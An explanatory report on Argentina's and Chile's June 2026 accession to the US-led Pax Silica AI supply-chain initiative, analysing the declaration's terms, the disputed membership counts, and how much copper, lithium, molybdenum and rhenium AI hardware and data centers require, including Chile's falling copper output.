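# The Minerals Behind Argentina's and Chile's Accession to Pax Silica in June 2026

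## What is Pax Silica, and what did Argentina and Chile sign in June 2026?

Pax Silica is a United States initiative to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence, from minerals and energy through chips to data centers. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound used to make silicon for chips. The State Department launched the initiative in Washington on 12 December 2025, when seven governments signed the roughly 500-word Pax Silica Declaration. Governments join by signing the declaration, as Argentina and Chile did in June 2026, in the week of the initiative's second summit.

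Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, is the initiative's architect and chairs its summits. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes its aim as building supply chains among US allies to reduce the world's dependence on China. The Declaration does not mention China. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the purpose more neutrally as reducing dependence on vulnerable supply chains, expanding production capacity in trusted countries, and increasing investment among the members.

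The signers divide the AI supply chain into layers. Software applications and the large AI models they run on are at the top, followed by communications networks, computing power and chips, advanced manufacturing, transport, mineral refining and processing, and energy. Most of the early members were included for their role in the upper and middle layers, while Argentina and Chile's role is near the bottom.

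Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank in Washington, calls the arrangement hub-and-spoke in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Every member signs the same general Declaration, and the United States makes separate agreements with individual partners based on what each can offer. Argentina, for example, signed a minerals framework with the United States in February 2026, four months before it joined.

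### What the signers of the Declaration agreed to

Minerals come up twice in the Declaration, whose full text Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). First, the signers expect growth in AI to drive demand for energy, critical minerals, manufacturing and hardware. Second, they "encourage efforts to partner" on a list of layers that includes "minerals refining and processing" but not mining. The omission may not mean much, since the list is expressly open-ended, but refining is the stage at which Washington worries most about China.

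Several other clauses bear on minerals without using the word:

- The signers want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to find reliable suppliers who follow fair market practices. A mining country can read this as an invitation to sell more to the other members. None of them undertakes to buy.
- They want to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, meaning sales at unfairly low prices. A new mine or refinery takes years to build and can fail if a competitor floods the market just as it opens, so this is probably the clause with the most to offer a mineral producer. It contains no price floor, tariff or other instrument.
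- They intend to cooperate on investment security, which in practice means screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies and infrastructure. In principle that could reach Chinese stakes in mines.
- In return, they will "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the whole range of AI technology. AthenaLab, a Chilean think tank, goes further in *Conscious Dependence* and describes the initiative as reserving access to the most advanced models for its members. The Declaration has no such rule.

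The text's operative verbs are recognize, believe, encourage, seek, intend and endeavor. It sets no quantities or deadlines, creates no body to check whether members comply, and contains no penalties or rule for leaving. It does not oblige Chile to supply copper or anyone else to buy it. Australian Mining, a trade magazine, called it non-binding within days of the launch, and the wording supports that description. The missing exit rule matters little, because a government with no obligations can leave at any time.

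The legal status of the texts signed at the summit is a political issue in Argentina because the constitution gives Congress a say over treaties. In a draft resolution in the Chamber of Deputies, opposition deputy Maximiliano Ferraro asked the government whether the texts were binding and whether they amounted to a treaty that Congress would have to approve. Based on their wording alone, they appear to be neither binding nor a treaty of that kind.

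### Some mining terms

Claims about the two countries' minerals often go wrong because the same tonne of copper or lithium can appear under several names.

A critical mineral is one that a government lists as economically important and at risk of supply disruption. Lithium is on the US list, for example, because batteries need it and a handful of countries supply most of it. Each government draws up its own list, so a mineral can be critical in one country but not in another. Chile's Ministry of Mining published a National Critical Minerals Strategy on 27 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Chilean government launches National Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026), describes the strategy's definition of a critical mineral as deliberately flexible.

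A resource is mineral in the ground that someone might one day extract economically. A reserve is the part of it that a company could mine at a profit with present technology, prices and permits. If drillers find copper under a mountain, the country's resources grow, but the copper becomes a reserve only when engineers can show that a mine there would be profitable and that the authorities would allow it. If the copper price then collapses, some of the reserve goes back to being only a resource.

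Phenomenal World's *Lithium Experiments* (2025), which draws on the US Geological Survey, gives Chile 190 million tonnes of copper reserves, about 19 percent of the world's total, and 9.3 million tonnes of lithium reserves, "approximately 31 percent of global supply". The last phrase should say "global reserves", since supply is the amount produced each year. Both figures are for reserves, and a country with large reserves can still produce little.

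Lithium figures are also easy to misread because some are in tonnes of lithium and others in tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent (LCE). The industry uses LCE because producers sell lithium as carbonate, hydroxide and other compounds, each with a different lithium content. One tonne of lithium metal equals about 5.3 tonnes of LCE, so Chile's 9.3 million tonnes of lithium is the same amount as about 49 million tonnes of LCE.

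Copper usually leaves a mine as concentrate, which is ore that the company has ground up and enriched until it is typically 25 to 30 percent copper. Concentrate is still too impure to make into cable. Refining makes such half-finished material pure enough for industry. For copper, a smelter first melts the concentrate down to crude metal, and a refinery then uses an electric current to deposit nearly pure copper on metal plates. A country that exports concentrate depends on smelters abroad to process it.

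An offtake agreement is a contract in which a buyer commits to take a stated share or amount of a mine's future output. For example, a carmaker might agree to buy a quarter of what a planned lithium plant will produce over ten years. The developer can borrow from a bank against that contract, but not against the Pax Silica Declaration. Bean lists specific offtake agreements for critical minerals among the things that would give the initiative credibility by its first anniversary in December 2026.

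### Who signed for Argentina and Chile, and when

The second summit took place at the US Institute of Peace in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Officials from at least two dozen countries attended, along with AI companies and investors. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, had already reported in *EU, U.S., China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, that the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined on 23 June. The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

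Argentina's foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, announced his country's accession on 24 June, and the ambassador in Washington, Alec Oxenford, signed. The two Argentine deputies who have asked the government about it give different dates for the signature. Ferraro puts it on 25 June, while María Teresa García puts it on 24 June in her own draft resolution in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2026). Ferraro's date is the better one because it falls on the opening day of the summit, the day after Quirno's announcement. García also gets another date wrong. In her request she writes that Argentina signed the bilateral minerals framework on 24 June, but in her explanatory notes she correctly dates that to February.

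A second problem with Argentina is that Ferraro names only one document that Oxenford signed, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, a separate text about AI policy released at the same summit. Signing that alone would not make Argentina a member of Pax Silica. But Helberg told the summit on 25 June that Argentina was joining that week, Jewish Insider reported. On the same day, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau named it among the new signatories, according to the news agency IANS in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department then included Argentina in its list of new members. Argentina almost certainly signed both the Joint Statement and the Pax Silica text. Ferraro seems to have allowed for this, since he also asked for copies of anything else the ambassador had signed.

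The record is clearer for Chile. AthenaLab reports that the Chilean ambassador to the United States signed the Declaration on 26 June, and Chile also joined the AI statement.

### Twenty-two members, or 24, or 35?

Press counts of the signers at the summit range from "over 20" to 35, mostly because reports confuse the Pax Silica Declaration with the AI statement. The State Department published a separate list for each on 26 June, according to *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) by MLex, a regulatory news service. The lists show ten new signers of the declaration and nearly three dozen signers of the AI statement.

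Helberg had spoken of nine newcomers the day before. The tenth is El Salvador, which appears among the State Department's ten in *EE. UU. publica los primeros resultados de la cumbre Pax Silica 2026* (2026), an article on the Spanish-language news site Ecoportal that mistakenly presents the ten as new signers of the AI statement. El Salvador's exact signing date is less certain. *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, has all ten signing on 25 June but is filed under 26 June, and its signing date is wrong for Chile if AthenaLab is right. The safest statement is that El Salvador signed on 25 or 26 June, probably after Helberg's speech.

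With El Salvador in, the membership at the end of the summit looks like this:

| Signed the Declaration | Governments | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| Between January and the June summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| Week of the June summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |

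The first two rows are based on information from Australia's industry department and the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), its notice for a January event where Helberg spoke. The third row lists the existing members named in Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, except those who joined in June. GovCon Exec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* confirms that Norway signed.

This explains most of the other numbers. Helberg's 22 leaves out El Salvador, which he had not mentioned, and presumably the United States, which he may not have thought of as having joined its own initiative. An Argentine deputy, María Cecilia Ibañez (2026), gives 23 in a bill, which fits the same list with the United States included. Startmag counts 24, but lists the United Arab Emirates twice. By August ITIF was counting 25 signatories. Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, which also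 makes 25 without Taiwan, which endorsed the Declaration's principles in a separate joint statement and is not formally a signatory. Either one more government joined over the summer or somebody is counting a borderline case differently, but neither would affect Argentina or Chile.

The figure of 35 is the number of countries and regions that signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The ministry also published the statement, whose full title is *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is mostly about regulation and investment. The signers favor rules that encourage AI companies to build and expand, and they want venture capital to move more easily across borders. They also plan to work together on data centers, access to computing power,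 and both open and closed AI models.

In the AI policy text, the signers call critical minerals part of the "physical backbone" of AI and plan joint research and development to help produce them. Oddly, the supply-chain text covers only refining and processing minerals, not producing them. Neither text specifies a tonnage, and joint research is still far from delivering any minerals.

Several governments signed the AI statement without being members of Pax Silica. Italy did, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*, and Helberg hinted that Italy would soon sign the Declaration too. Estonia became an observer and signed what its foreign ministry called the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence" in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Such similar official names make the confusion in the press understandable. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain,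 Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports both that Pax Silica has grown to 35 members, including Bahrain, and that Bahrain has not been admitted.

García's resolution uses the larger count. It names 17 signers of "Pax Silica" and adds "another 16 countries", which makes 33, or 35 with Argentina and the United States. She was very likely working from the list for the AI statement.

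### What else came out of the summit

Helberg announced several ventures on the first day, including PaxPass, an application meant to speed the movement of high-value goods in the AI supply chain, starting with shipments through Panama. The United States promised $50 million for it. He also announced a joint US-Kazakh economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supply, which he hoped would be the first of a handful across the member countries, and the Foundry School, a training program in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University. None of the projects that Jewish Insider listed was in Argentina or Chile, though the Kazakh zone is an example of what a minerals project under the initiative might look like.

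PaxPass has made the most progress, though it is still at an early stage. On 12 August, the State Department invited bids for a platform that would verify shipments cryptographically and speed up processing for those that qualify. Applications closed eight days later. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the public listing showed total funding of $0, although the department had described $50 million, and could not confirm any award as of 17 November. Bean gives the sum as $50 billion, which must be an error. A later phase would include some other Latin American economies, and Bean thinks the tracking data could help governments enforce export controls on critical minerals.

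In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund, the initiative's main source of money, and to attract private and sovereign investors. The fund's targets include critical minerals. Bureaucracy Times could not determine from the records it examined how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a smaller retreat convened by Helberg. They proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation, and agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The ten were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab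 Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which had joined Pax Silica before the June summit. Argentina and Chile did not sign. This may be mostly because they were not invited, as the State Department billed the event as a "Founders Retreat".

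## What did Helberg mean by "material complementarities", and what does AI hardware need?

Helberg most likely used "material complementarities" to mean that the members of Pax Silica are short of different things and can supply one another. The United States, Japan and South Korea have companies that design and make chips, but they import much of their metal. Argentina and Chile have copper and lithium deposits but make no advanced chips. The description fits copper well and lithium fairly well, because data centers need both, but it doesn't fit most of the special materials inside the chips, which come from elsewhere.

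### Where the phrase comes from

Jewish Insider quotes at length from the summit speech in which Helberg named Argentina and Chile as new members, but its report does not include the phrase "material complementarities". It is therefore unclear when Helberg used the phrase, whether those were the exact words, and which minerals they referred to.

The closest dated remark is about Argentina. Idiart (2026), in *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina*, reported for the newspaper La Nación that Helberg had praised the two governments' "gran convergencia de valores" (great convergence of values) at the June summit. If "material complementarities" comes from the same remarks, "material" may only mean practical, in contrast to shared values. It could then cover energy, capital and engineers as well as minerals, but this is a guess.

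Helberg was clearer about minerals at a press briefing on the December 2025 launch, where he said that countries were for the first time organizing around "compute, silica, and minerals and energy as a shared strategic asset", according to Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo-Pacific AI play*. Compute means the processing power that AI models need. The State Department uses nearly the same list in its description of the initiative, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported in January. Helberg also said at the briefing that the 20th century had run on oil and steel and that the 21st would run on "compute and minerals".

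The comparison with oil is misleading in one respect, because a power station burns oil and then needs more, whereas the copper in a data center stays there for decades and can be recycled afterwards. If copper deliveries stopped, existing data centers would continue to work, but companies would have trouble building new ones. That would still be a serious problem for an industry growing this fast, but governments would have more time to react than they do in an oil embargo.

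The word "shared" is also an exaggeration, because Chile's constitution gives the state ownership of minerals in the ground, Argentina's gives it to the provinces, and the Declaration changes neither.

Helberg's comment on Norway comes closer to the idea of complementarity. When Norway joined, he singled out its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, and its critical mineral reserves, GovCon Exec reported. In other words, Norway could contribute money and minerals to a group that already had chipmakers. He mentioned Norway's reserves but no production for the other members.

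The Argentine government described its accession in similar terms. Foreign minister Quirno tied it to the February agreement with Washington on supplying and processing critical minerals, according to Pollio's (2026) Buenos Aires Herald article, *Argentina joins the Pax Silica alliance*.

### Three tests for a complementarity

Two countries are complementary in a mineral if one has a surplus of it that can fill the other's shortage. For Pax Silica, this breaks down into three tests:

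- The partners need the mineral. They must use it in AI hardware or in the power systems that supply it, and they must produce too little themselves.
- The country can export it. Deposits do not count until there is a mine, a way to get the product to a port, and some output that no other buyer has already contracted.
- Partners can do the steps between mine and factory. If only a Chinese company can refine the mineral or turn it into a component, the dependence on China has just moved further along the chain.

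Chilean copper for Japan passes all three tests. Japan uses a great deal of copper and mines practically none, Chile exports it, and Japanese smelters can process the concentrate. Argentine copper passes on need but, for now, fails on exports. The country's mining secretary counts 124 million tonnes in the ground, S&P Global (2026) reported, but Argentina has exported almost none since its Alumbrera mine closed in 2018.

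Processing is the hardest part of the supply chain for the region as a whole. Latin America mines 38.7 percent of the world's copper but refines only 10.8 percent, while China refines 45 percent, according to IIMP, Peru's institute of mining engineers. Federico Vaccarezza, an Argentine economist whom Pollio interviewed, asked whether Argentina will supply only raw materials or also develop a competitive knowledge economy. Either outcome would count as complementary, because a country can sell raw materials to a chipmaking country for decades without ever making anything more advanced itself.

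Pax Silica is also not necessary for passing all three tests. Copper already moves from countries with a surplus to countries with a shortage because traders profit from it. The initiative adds something only if it leads to mines, refineries or contracts that the market would not have produced.

### Which of these minerals do the partners lack?

The Atlantic Council's *From alignment to action* (2026), a report on the US-Argentine minerals partnership, predicts that the United States will be short of several minerals for years, including copper, lithium, nickel, graphite and heavy rare earths, even as new mines open. It attributes the shortages to American geology and how long it takes to open a mine. According to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2025*, net imports made up 45 percent of US copper consumption and more than half of US lithium consumption in 2024.

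The survey also decides which minerals are on the US critical list. In November 2025, a month before the launch of Pax Silica, it added copper, silver, rhenium and boron. Lithium was already on the list. Molybdenum is not, because the United States mines more than it uses.

AI is only one reason for the concern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mines to Markets* lists military equipment, energy and communications infrastructure alongside semiconductors and AI data centers. So when a government official calls a mineral essential for AI, it is worth asking how much of it AI uses, and where.

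### Copper inside the chip

Chipmakers began replacing aluminum with copper in the wiring between transistors in the late 1990s. Every advanced AI chip contains copper, but only a tiny amount.

Factories build advanced chips on silicon disks, called wafers, that are 300 millimeters across. A layer of copper ten micrometers deep over a whole wafer, a generous allowance for all its wiring, would weigh about 6 grams. The world's factories can process around ten million of these wafers a month, so as a rough upper estimate, a year's wafers would contain less than 800 tonnes of copper. The world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year. Because factories waste some copper, they could use several times the estimated amount, but that would still be too little to matter to Chile.

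### Copper around the chip

Nearly all the copper used for AI is in the equipment that connects, powers and cools the chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system introduced in 2024, links 72 AI processors with more than 5,000 copper cables, about two miles in total. Nvidia chose copper over optical fiber for these short distances because optical links would have needed extra components that use a lot of power.

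Electricity reaches the cabinet through transformers, switchgear, cables and busbars (solid metal bars that carry large currents). All of these contain copper, as do the windings of the backup generators. In newer data centers, liquid flows through copper plates mounted on the processors to carry heat away, and the chillers that cool the liquid typically have copper tubing.

The Copper Development Association, a US industry body, puts the total at about 27 tonnes per megawatt of data center capacity. A 10-gigawatt build-out, the size of the Stargate program that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025, would then need:

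- 27 tonnes per megawatt × 10,000 megawatts = 270,000 tonnes of copper
- 270,000 tonnes ÷ 23 million tonnes = 1.2 percent of one year's world mine output

This is less than three weeks of Chile's production, and it is needed only once. If the companies took five years to build the 10 gigawatts, they would use 54,000 tonnes a year, or about 0.2 percent of annual world output.

The main weakness of the calculation is the figure of 27 tonnes per megawatt, which comes from an industry that sells copper and predates the densely packed halls that companies now build for AI. At 50 tonnes per megawatt, which would be high, the total comes to 500,000 tonnes, or 2.2 percent of a year's output. Copper use could also fall. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, and therefore less metal. One megawatt takes about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, which is common in today's cabinets,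 but 1,250 amperes at the 800 volts Nvidia plans to adopt. Builders can also use aluminum for many of the larger cables and busbars.

Much larger figures have circulated, including one that was probably in pounds rather than tons. In a 2025 article about the move to 800 volts, Nvidia originally wrote that the busbars of a single one-gigawatt data center could require half a million tons of copper. At that rate, the busbars for 10 gigawatts would take up more than a fifth of world mine output. But the same article also gave 200 kilograms per one-megawatt cabinet, which is 200 tonnes per gigawatt.

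The 27 tonnes also exclude the power plants, so how much copper AI needs depends partly on how the companies generate their electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) that a gas plant contains about 1.1 tonnes of copper per megawatt and a solar farm about 2.8. Supplying 10 gigawatts from gas would therefore add about 11,000 tonnes. Solar panels produce, on average, perhaps a quarter of their maximum output, so the same supply would take 40 gigawatts of panels and about 113,000 tonnes of copper, before counting batteries and new transmission lines.

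### How much of the world's copper will AI take?

Forecasts from 2025 suggest that data centers will use around 1 to 2 percent of the world's copper. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected a share of about 2 percent in 2030. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast that data centers would use an average of about 400,000 tonnes a year over the next decade, with a peak of 572,000 tonnes in 2028. At 27 tonnes per megawatt, the average would be enough for some 15 gigawatts of new data centers a year. Both forecasts cover all data centers, not just those for AI, and both may now be too low because companies have since raised their building plans. Even twice as much construction would raise the share to only about 4 percent.

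Total copper demand is growing much faster than that in absolute terms. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) projects that it will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and that supply will fall 10 million tonnes short unless companies open more mines and recycle more. Most of the increase comes from power grids, electric cars, air conditioning and other ordinary uses. The Argentine foreign ministry also expects demand for critical minerals to grow significantly, and in *Minerales críticos* (2026) it attributes their growing importance to the energy transition, geopolitical competition and digital technology.

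Data centers can't be built without copper, but AI companies are unlikely to be the ones who go without in a shortage. At an assumed price of $12,000 a tonne, the 270,000 tonnes in the example would cost about $3.2 billion. OpenAI and its partners put the cost of 10 gigawatts at $500 billion, so copper would be less than 1 percent of the total. A data center developer could therefore absorb a doubling of the copper price far more easily than a cable manufacturer or a homebuilder. A shortage would mostly affect AI companies indirectly, through slower grid connections and longer waits for transformers.

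### Lithium for batteries

AI needs lithium mainly for batteries, and the amount depends on what the batteries are used for. Chips contain no significant amount of lithium. Some of the optical devices that send data through fiber use a lithium compound, lithium niobate, but only in small quantities.

Data centers have traditionally used batteries to keep computers running when the grid fails, for the seconds or minutes it takes to start the generators. Lithium-ion batteries are replacing lead-acid ones for this purpose because they are smaller and last longer. Data centers now also use batteries to smooth their demand for power. Thousands of processors training one model start and pause together, so power use jumps up and down in a way that can disturb the grid. xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries, each about the size of a shipping container, at its Colossus data center in Memphis. The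 most demanding use is storing hours of electricity, so that a data center can run on solar power in the evening or draw less from the grid at peak times.

A lithium battery of the type common in storage contains roughly 0.6 kilograms of LCE per kilowatt-hour. World lithium production in 2024 was about 240,000 tonnes, or some 1.27 million tonnes of LCE. For the same 10 gigawatts of data centers:

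| Battery capacity | Energy stored | Lithium needed (LCE) | Share of 2024 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 gigawatt-hours | 1,000 tonnes | 0.1 percent |
| 4 hours | 40 gigawatt-hours | 24,000 tonnes | 1.9 percent |

AI hardly matters to a lithium producer if data centers use batteries only for backup, but if they regularly install several hours of storage, AI's share of lithium demand becomes similar to its share of copper demand. Forecasts of AI's share are harder to find for lithium than for copper, mainly because analysts tend to count data center batteries under stationary storage, together with batteries at solar farms and on the public grid. That category is growing quickly, but only partly because of AI.

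Lithium is also easier to do without. A data center can use lead-acid batteries for backup and gas turbines for longer outages, and Chinese manufacturers already sell sodium batteries for grid storage. The partners do need lithium, but far more of it for electric cars than for AI.

### Molybdenum, rhenium, silver and boron

The two countries also produce several minor minerals with documented uses in AI hardware or its power supply. The last column of the table gives the US position.

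| Mineral | In chips and electronics | In power and cooling | US supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum | Thin layers of wiring in advanced memory chips | Heat- and corrosion-resistant steel in power plants and pipes | Net exporter |
| Rhenium | None of importance | Blades in the hottest part of some gas turbines | Imports most of it |
| Silver | Solder and conductive pastes | Electrical contacts and solar panels | Imports most of it |
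| Boron | Additive that changes how silicon conducts; glass fiber in circuit boards | Magnets in motors and fans | A leading producer |

Adding a few percent of rhenium to the nickel alloys in some turbine blades lets the blades keep their shape at temperatures that would deform ordinary alloys. Data center developers who cannot get a grid connection soon enough have been buying gas turbines, including models derived from jet engines, so the AI boom adds to demand for these alloys. The world produces only around 60 tonnes of rhenium a year. Producers recover it when they process molybdenum, which is itself mostly a by-product of copper mining, so they cannot easily increase output when the price rises. Most rhenium still goes into aircraft engines, though, and it is unclear how much the turbines for data centers need.

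Molybdenum has a new use inside chips. In 2025, Lam Research, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, introduced a machine that deposits the metal in layers a few atoms thick. Memory makers are switching from tungsten because molybdenum conducts better in very narrow lines. However, the layers are so thin that chips use little molybdenum, just as they use little copper for wiring, and steelmakers will remain by far the largest buyers of molybdenum.

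The United States has enough molybdenum and boron that it does not need South America's. Japan and South Korea import nearly all of theirs, so there could still be a complementarity with them. The case for silver is weaker than its wide use in electronics suggests, because solar panels, jewelry and investors take much more of it than data centers do.

### Chip materials that neither country supplies

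Argentina and Chile are not known as major sources of gallium, germanium or high-purity quartz, three of the materials that chips and optical links depend on most directly.

Gallium is used in lasers for optical links and in efficient power converters. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, mostly as a by-product of refining alumina for aluminum. Germanium, used in optical fiber and some high-speed chips, is mainly a by-product of zinc, and China is also its largest producer. Neither Argentina nor Chile has a large alumina or zinc refining industry that could recover these metals. China restricted exports of both in 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in December 2024, but suspended the ban about a year later.

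The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* projects that by 2030 data centers will need gallium equal to more than a tenth of current supply. That is at least five times the share it gives for copper.

Manufacturers melt silicon for wafers in crucibles made of high-purity quartz, a form of silica. Even slight impurities in the crucible can ruin the silicon. Most of the quartz pure enough for this comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and one of the two main producers there purifies its quartz in Norway. The United States and Norway were both members of Pax Silica before Argentina and Chile joined.

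## Which minerals does Chile bring?

Chile is the world's largest producer of copper and rhenium, and one of the three largest producers of lithium and molybdenum. It already exports all four. But its copper output has barely grown in twenty years and is falling in 2026, which also limits its output of molybdenum and rhenium, both by-products of copper mining. Lithium production is the most likely of the four to grow soon, although no company can mine lithium in Chile without a contract with the state.

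The best figures for comparing countries come from four summaries that the US Geological Survey published in February 2026: Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), Jaskula's *Lithium* (2026), Polyak's *Molybdenum* (2026) and Polyak's *Rhenium* (2026). Their output figures for 2025 are estimates.

| Mineral | Chile's output, 2025 | Share of world output | World rank | Chile's reserves | Share of world reserves |
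|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5.3 million tonnes | 23 percent | 1st | 180 million tonnes | 18 percent |
| Lithium | 56,000 tonnes | 19 percent | 3rd | 9.2 million tonnes | 25 percent |
| Molybdenum | 42,000 tonnes | 16 percent | 2nd | 2.6 million tonnes | 15 percent |
| Rhenium | 30 tonnes | 37 percent | 1st | 1,300 tonnes | No world total |

Most of these shares are close to those in DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026), which gives Chile 23 percent of the world's copper, more than 20 percent of its lithium and nearly 15 percent of its molybdenum. The exception is rhenium, for which it gives Chile more than 46 percent. That was probably right on older data, since Chile's 29 tonnes in 2024 would be 46 or 47 percent of a world total of about 62 tonnes. The survey has since revised its 2024 figures for China, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and now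 puts the world total at about 80 tonnes. Chile's share is now 37 percent, although its output did not fall.

Chile's share of world lithium reserves has fallen below the 31 percent that Phenomenal World quoted. That figure came from an older edition, which listed about 30 million tonnes worldwide. The world total is now 37 million, while Chile's reserves have hardly changed and are still the largest of any country.

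### Why copper output has stopped growing

Chilean copper output peaked in 2018 at about 5.8 million tonnes, then declined gradually, recovered somewhat in 2024 and fell again in 2025, according to the *Informe de tendencias del mercado del cobre* from Cochilco, the state copper commission. In *Hoja de ruta para fortalecer la minería chilena*, a newspaper column on behalf of the mining ministry, González (2026) says that output now varies between 5 and 5.5 million tonnes a year and that recent investment has not raised it.

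One reason is that the ore is getting poorer. Companies tend to mine the richest parts of a deposit first, and many of Chile's big mines are decades old. If ore is 1 percent copper, a mine has to process 100 tonnes to get one tonne of metal. At 0.6 percent it has to process 167 tonnes, which takes more electricity, water and space for waste. If the mill is already at full capacity, the mine produces less copper.

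González writes that much of the investment sustains existing mines and makes up for falling ore grades, and that some pays for projects that will not produce until the next decade. Codelco, the state copper company, spent more than $5 billion turning Chuquicamata, a century-old open pit, into an underground mine. Without that project, the mine would have been running out of ore it could reach economically, so the money mostly preserved Chile's existing copper output.

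S&P Global's *Chile's mining ministry calls for continued high standards under new leadership* (2026) puts the investment pipeline at $104 billion over the next decade, the highest figure in 11 years. That total includes projects that replace exhausted pits as well as new mines.

In La Tercera's *El principal "freno de mano" de la minería* (2026), Joaquín Villarino, head of the Consejo Minero, the association of large mining companies, calls the permit system the main obstacle to investment. He represents the companies that apply for permits, so he has an interest in the matter, but the ministry largely agrees with him. González describes long and uncertain deadlines, vague criteria and agencies that duplicate one another's work. He also blames too little exploration and the repeal of laws that encouraged investment.

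Slow permits can explain why Chile has so few new mines, but not why existing mines are producing less. Even if President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, approved every pending project at once, companies would need years to build them. Its mining plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a guarantee of stable taxes for long-term projects and simpler procedures in place of some permits, both of which could help in the 2030s.

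### The fall in 2026

Chile is on course to produce less than 5 million tonnes of copper in 2026, the lowest figure since 2003, El Dínamo's *Su peor producción en dos décadas* (2026) reported. The forecasts got worse quickly:

- In August, Cochilco expected 5.27 million tonnes, a fall of 2.6 percent, according to Xinhua's *Chile eleva proyección de precio del cobre ante demanda global sólida* (2026).
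- By mid-September, the expected fall was 7 percent, and La República's *Chile prevé que producción de cobre caiga 7% este año* (2026) reported that the recovery would take two years.
- At the end of October, Cochilco cut its forecast to 4.94 million tonnes, a fall of 8.4 percent, as Puranoticia's *Cochilco eleva proyección del precio del cobre a US$5,95 para 2027* (2026) reported.

Cochilco's last forecast looks realistic because it does not depend on a strong fourth quarter. Output from January to September was 3.63 million tonnes, 8.5 percent less than a year earlier.

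The loss is about 450,000 tonnes, which is more than BloombergNEF expected all the world's data centers to use in an average year.

Three producers, Escondida, Codelco and Spence, account for 77 percent of the net fall. Escondida produced 1.35 million tonnes in 2025, according to Mining.com's *RANKED*, a list of the largest copper mines. That is a quarter of Chile's output. Gestión's *Producción de cobre de Chile marca su peor trimestre en dos décadas* (2026) attributes the weak third quarter to accidents, bad weather and operating problems, on top of declining ore quality. Accidents and weather are temporary, so some of the lost production should return. Cochilco has lowered its 2027 forecast from 5.55 million tonnes in August to 5.08 million, which would still recover about a third of the loss.

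High copper prices have not increased production so far. Cochilco expects copper to average $6.18 a pound in 2026, or about $13,600 a tonne, which gives the companies a strong incentive to produce as much as they can.

### Molybdenum and rhenium depend on copper

Chile has no mines that produce mainly molybdenum or rhenium. Both metals occur in the ore of its large copper deposits, and companies separate them in stages:

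1. A mill grinds the ore and mixes it with water and chemicals. Air bubbles carry the copper and molybdenum minerals to the surface as froth, leaving most of the waste rock behind.
2. A second round of flotation separates the molybdenum mineral from the copper concentrate.
3. A roaster heats the molybdenum concentrate in air and turns it into molybdenum oxide, which steelmakers buy.
4. The rhenium evaporates during roasting. The plant washes it out of the gas and makes it into a salt or pure metal.

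Some copper mines dissolve the metal out of the ore with acid instead, and that process yields neither by-product.

Rhenium earns too little for anyone to open a copper mine for it. At average 2025 prices, Chile's copper was worth about $51 billion, its molybdenum about $2.1 billion and its rhenium less than $80 million. Copper companies deduct by-product revenue from their costs, as Plusmining's *The little-known boost of Molybdenum to copper* explains. A high molybdenum price can therefore help keep a struggling copper mine open, but a high rhenium price makes almost no difference. The price of rhenium metal rose 90 percent in 2025, but world output rose only 1 percent.

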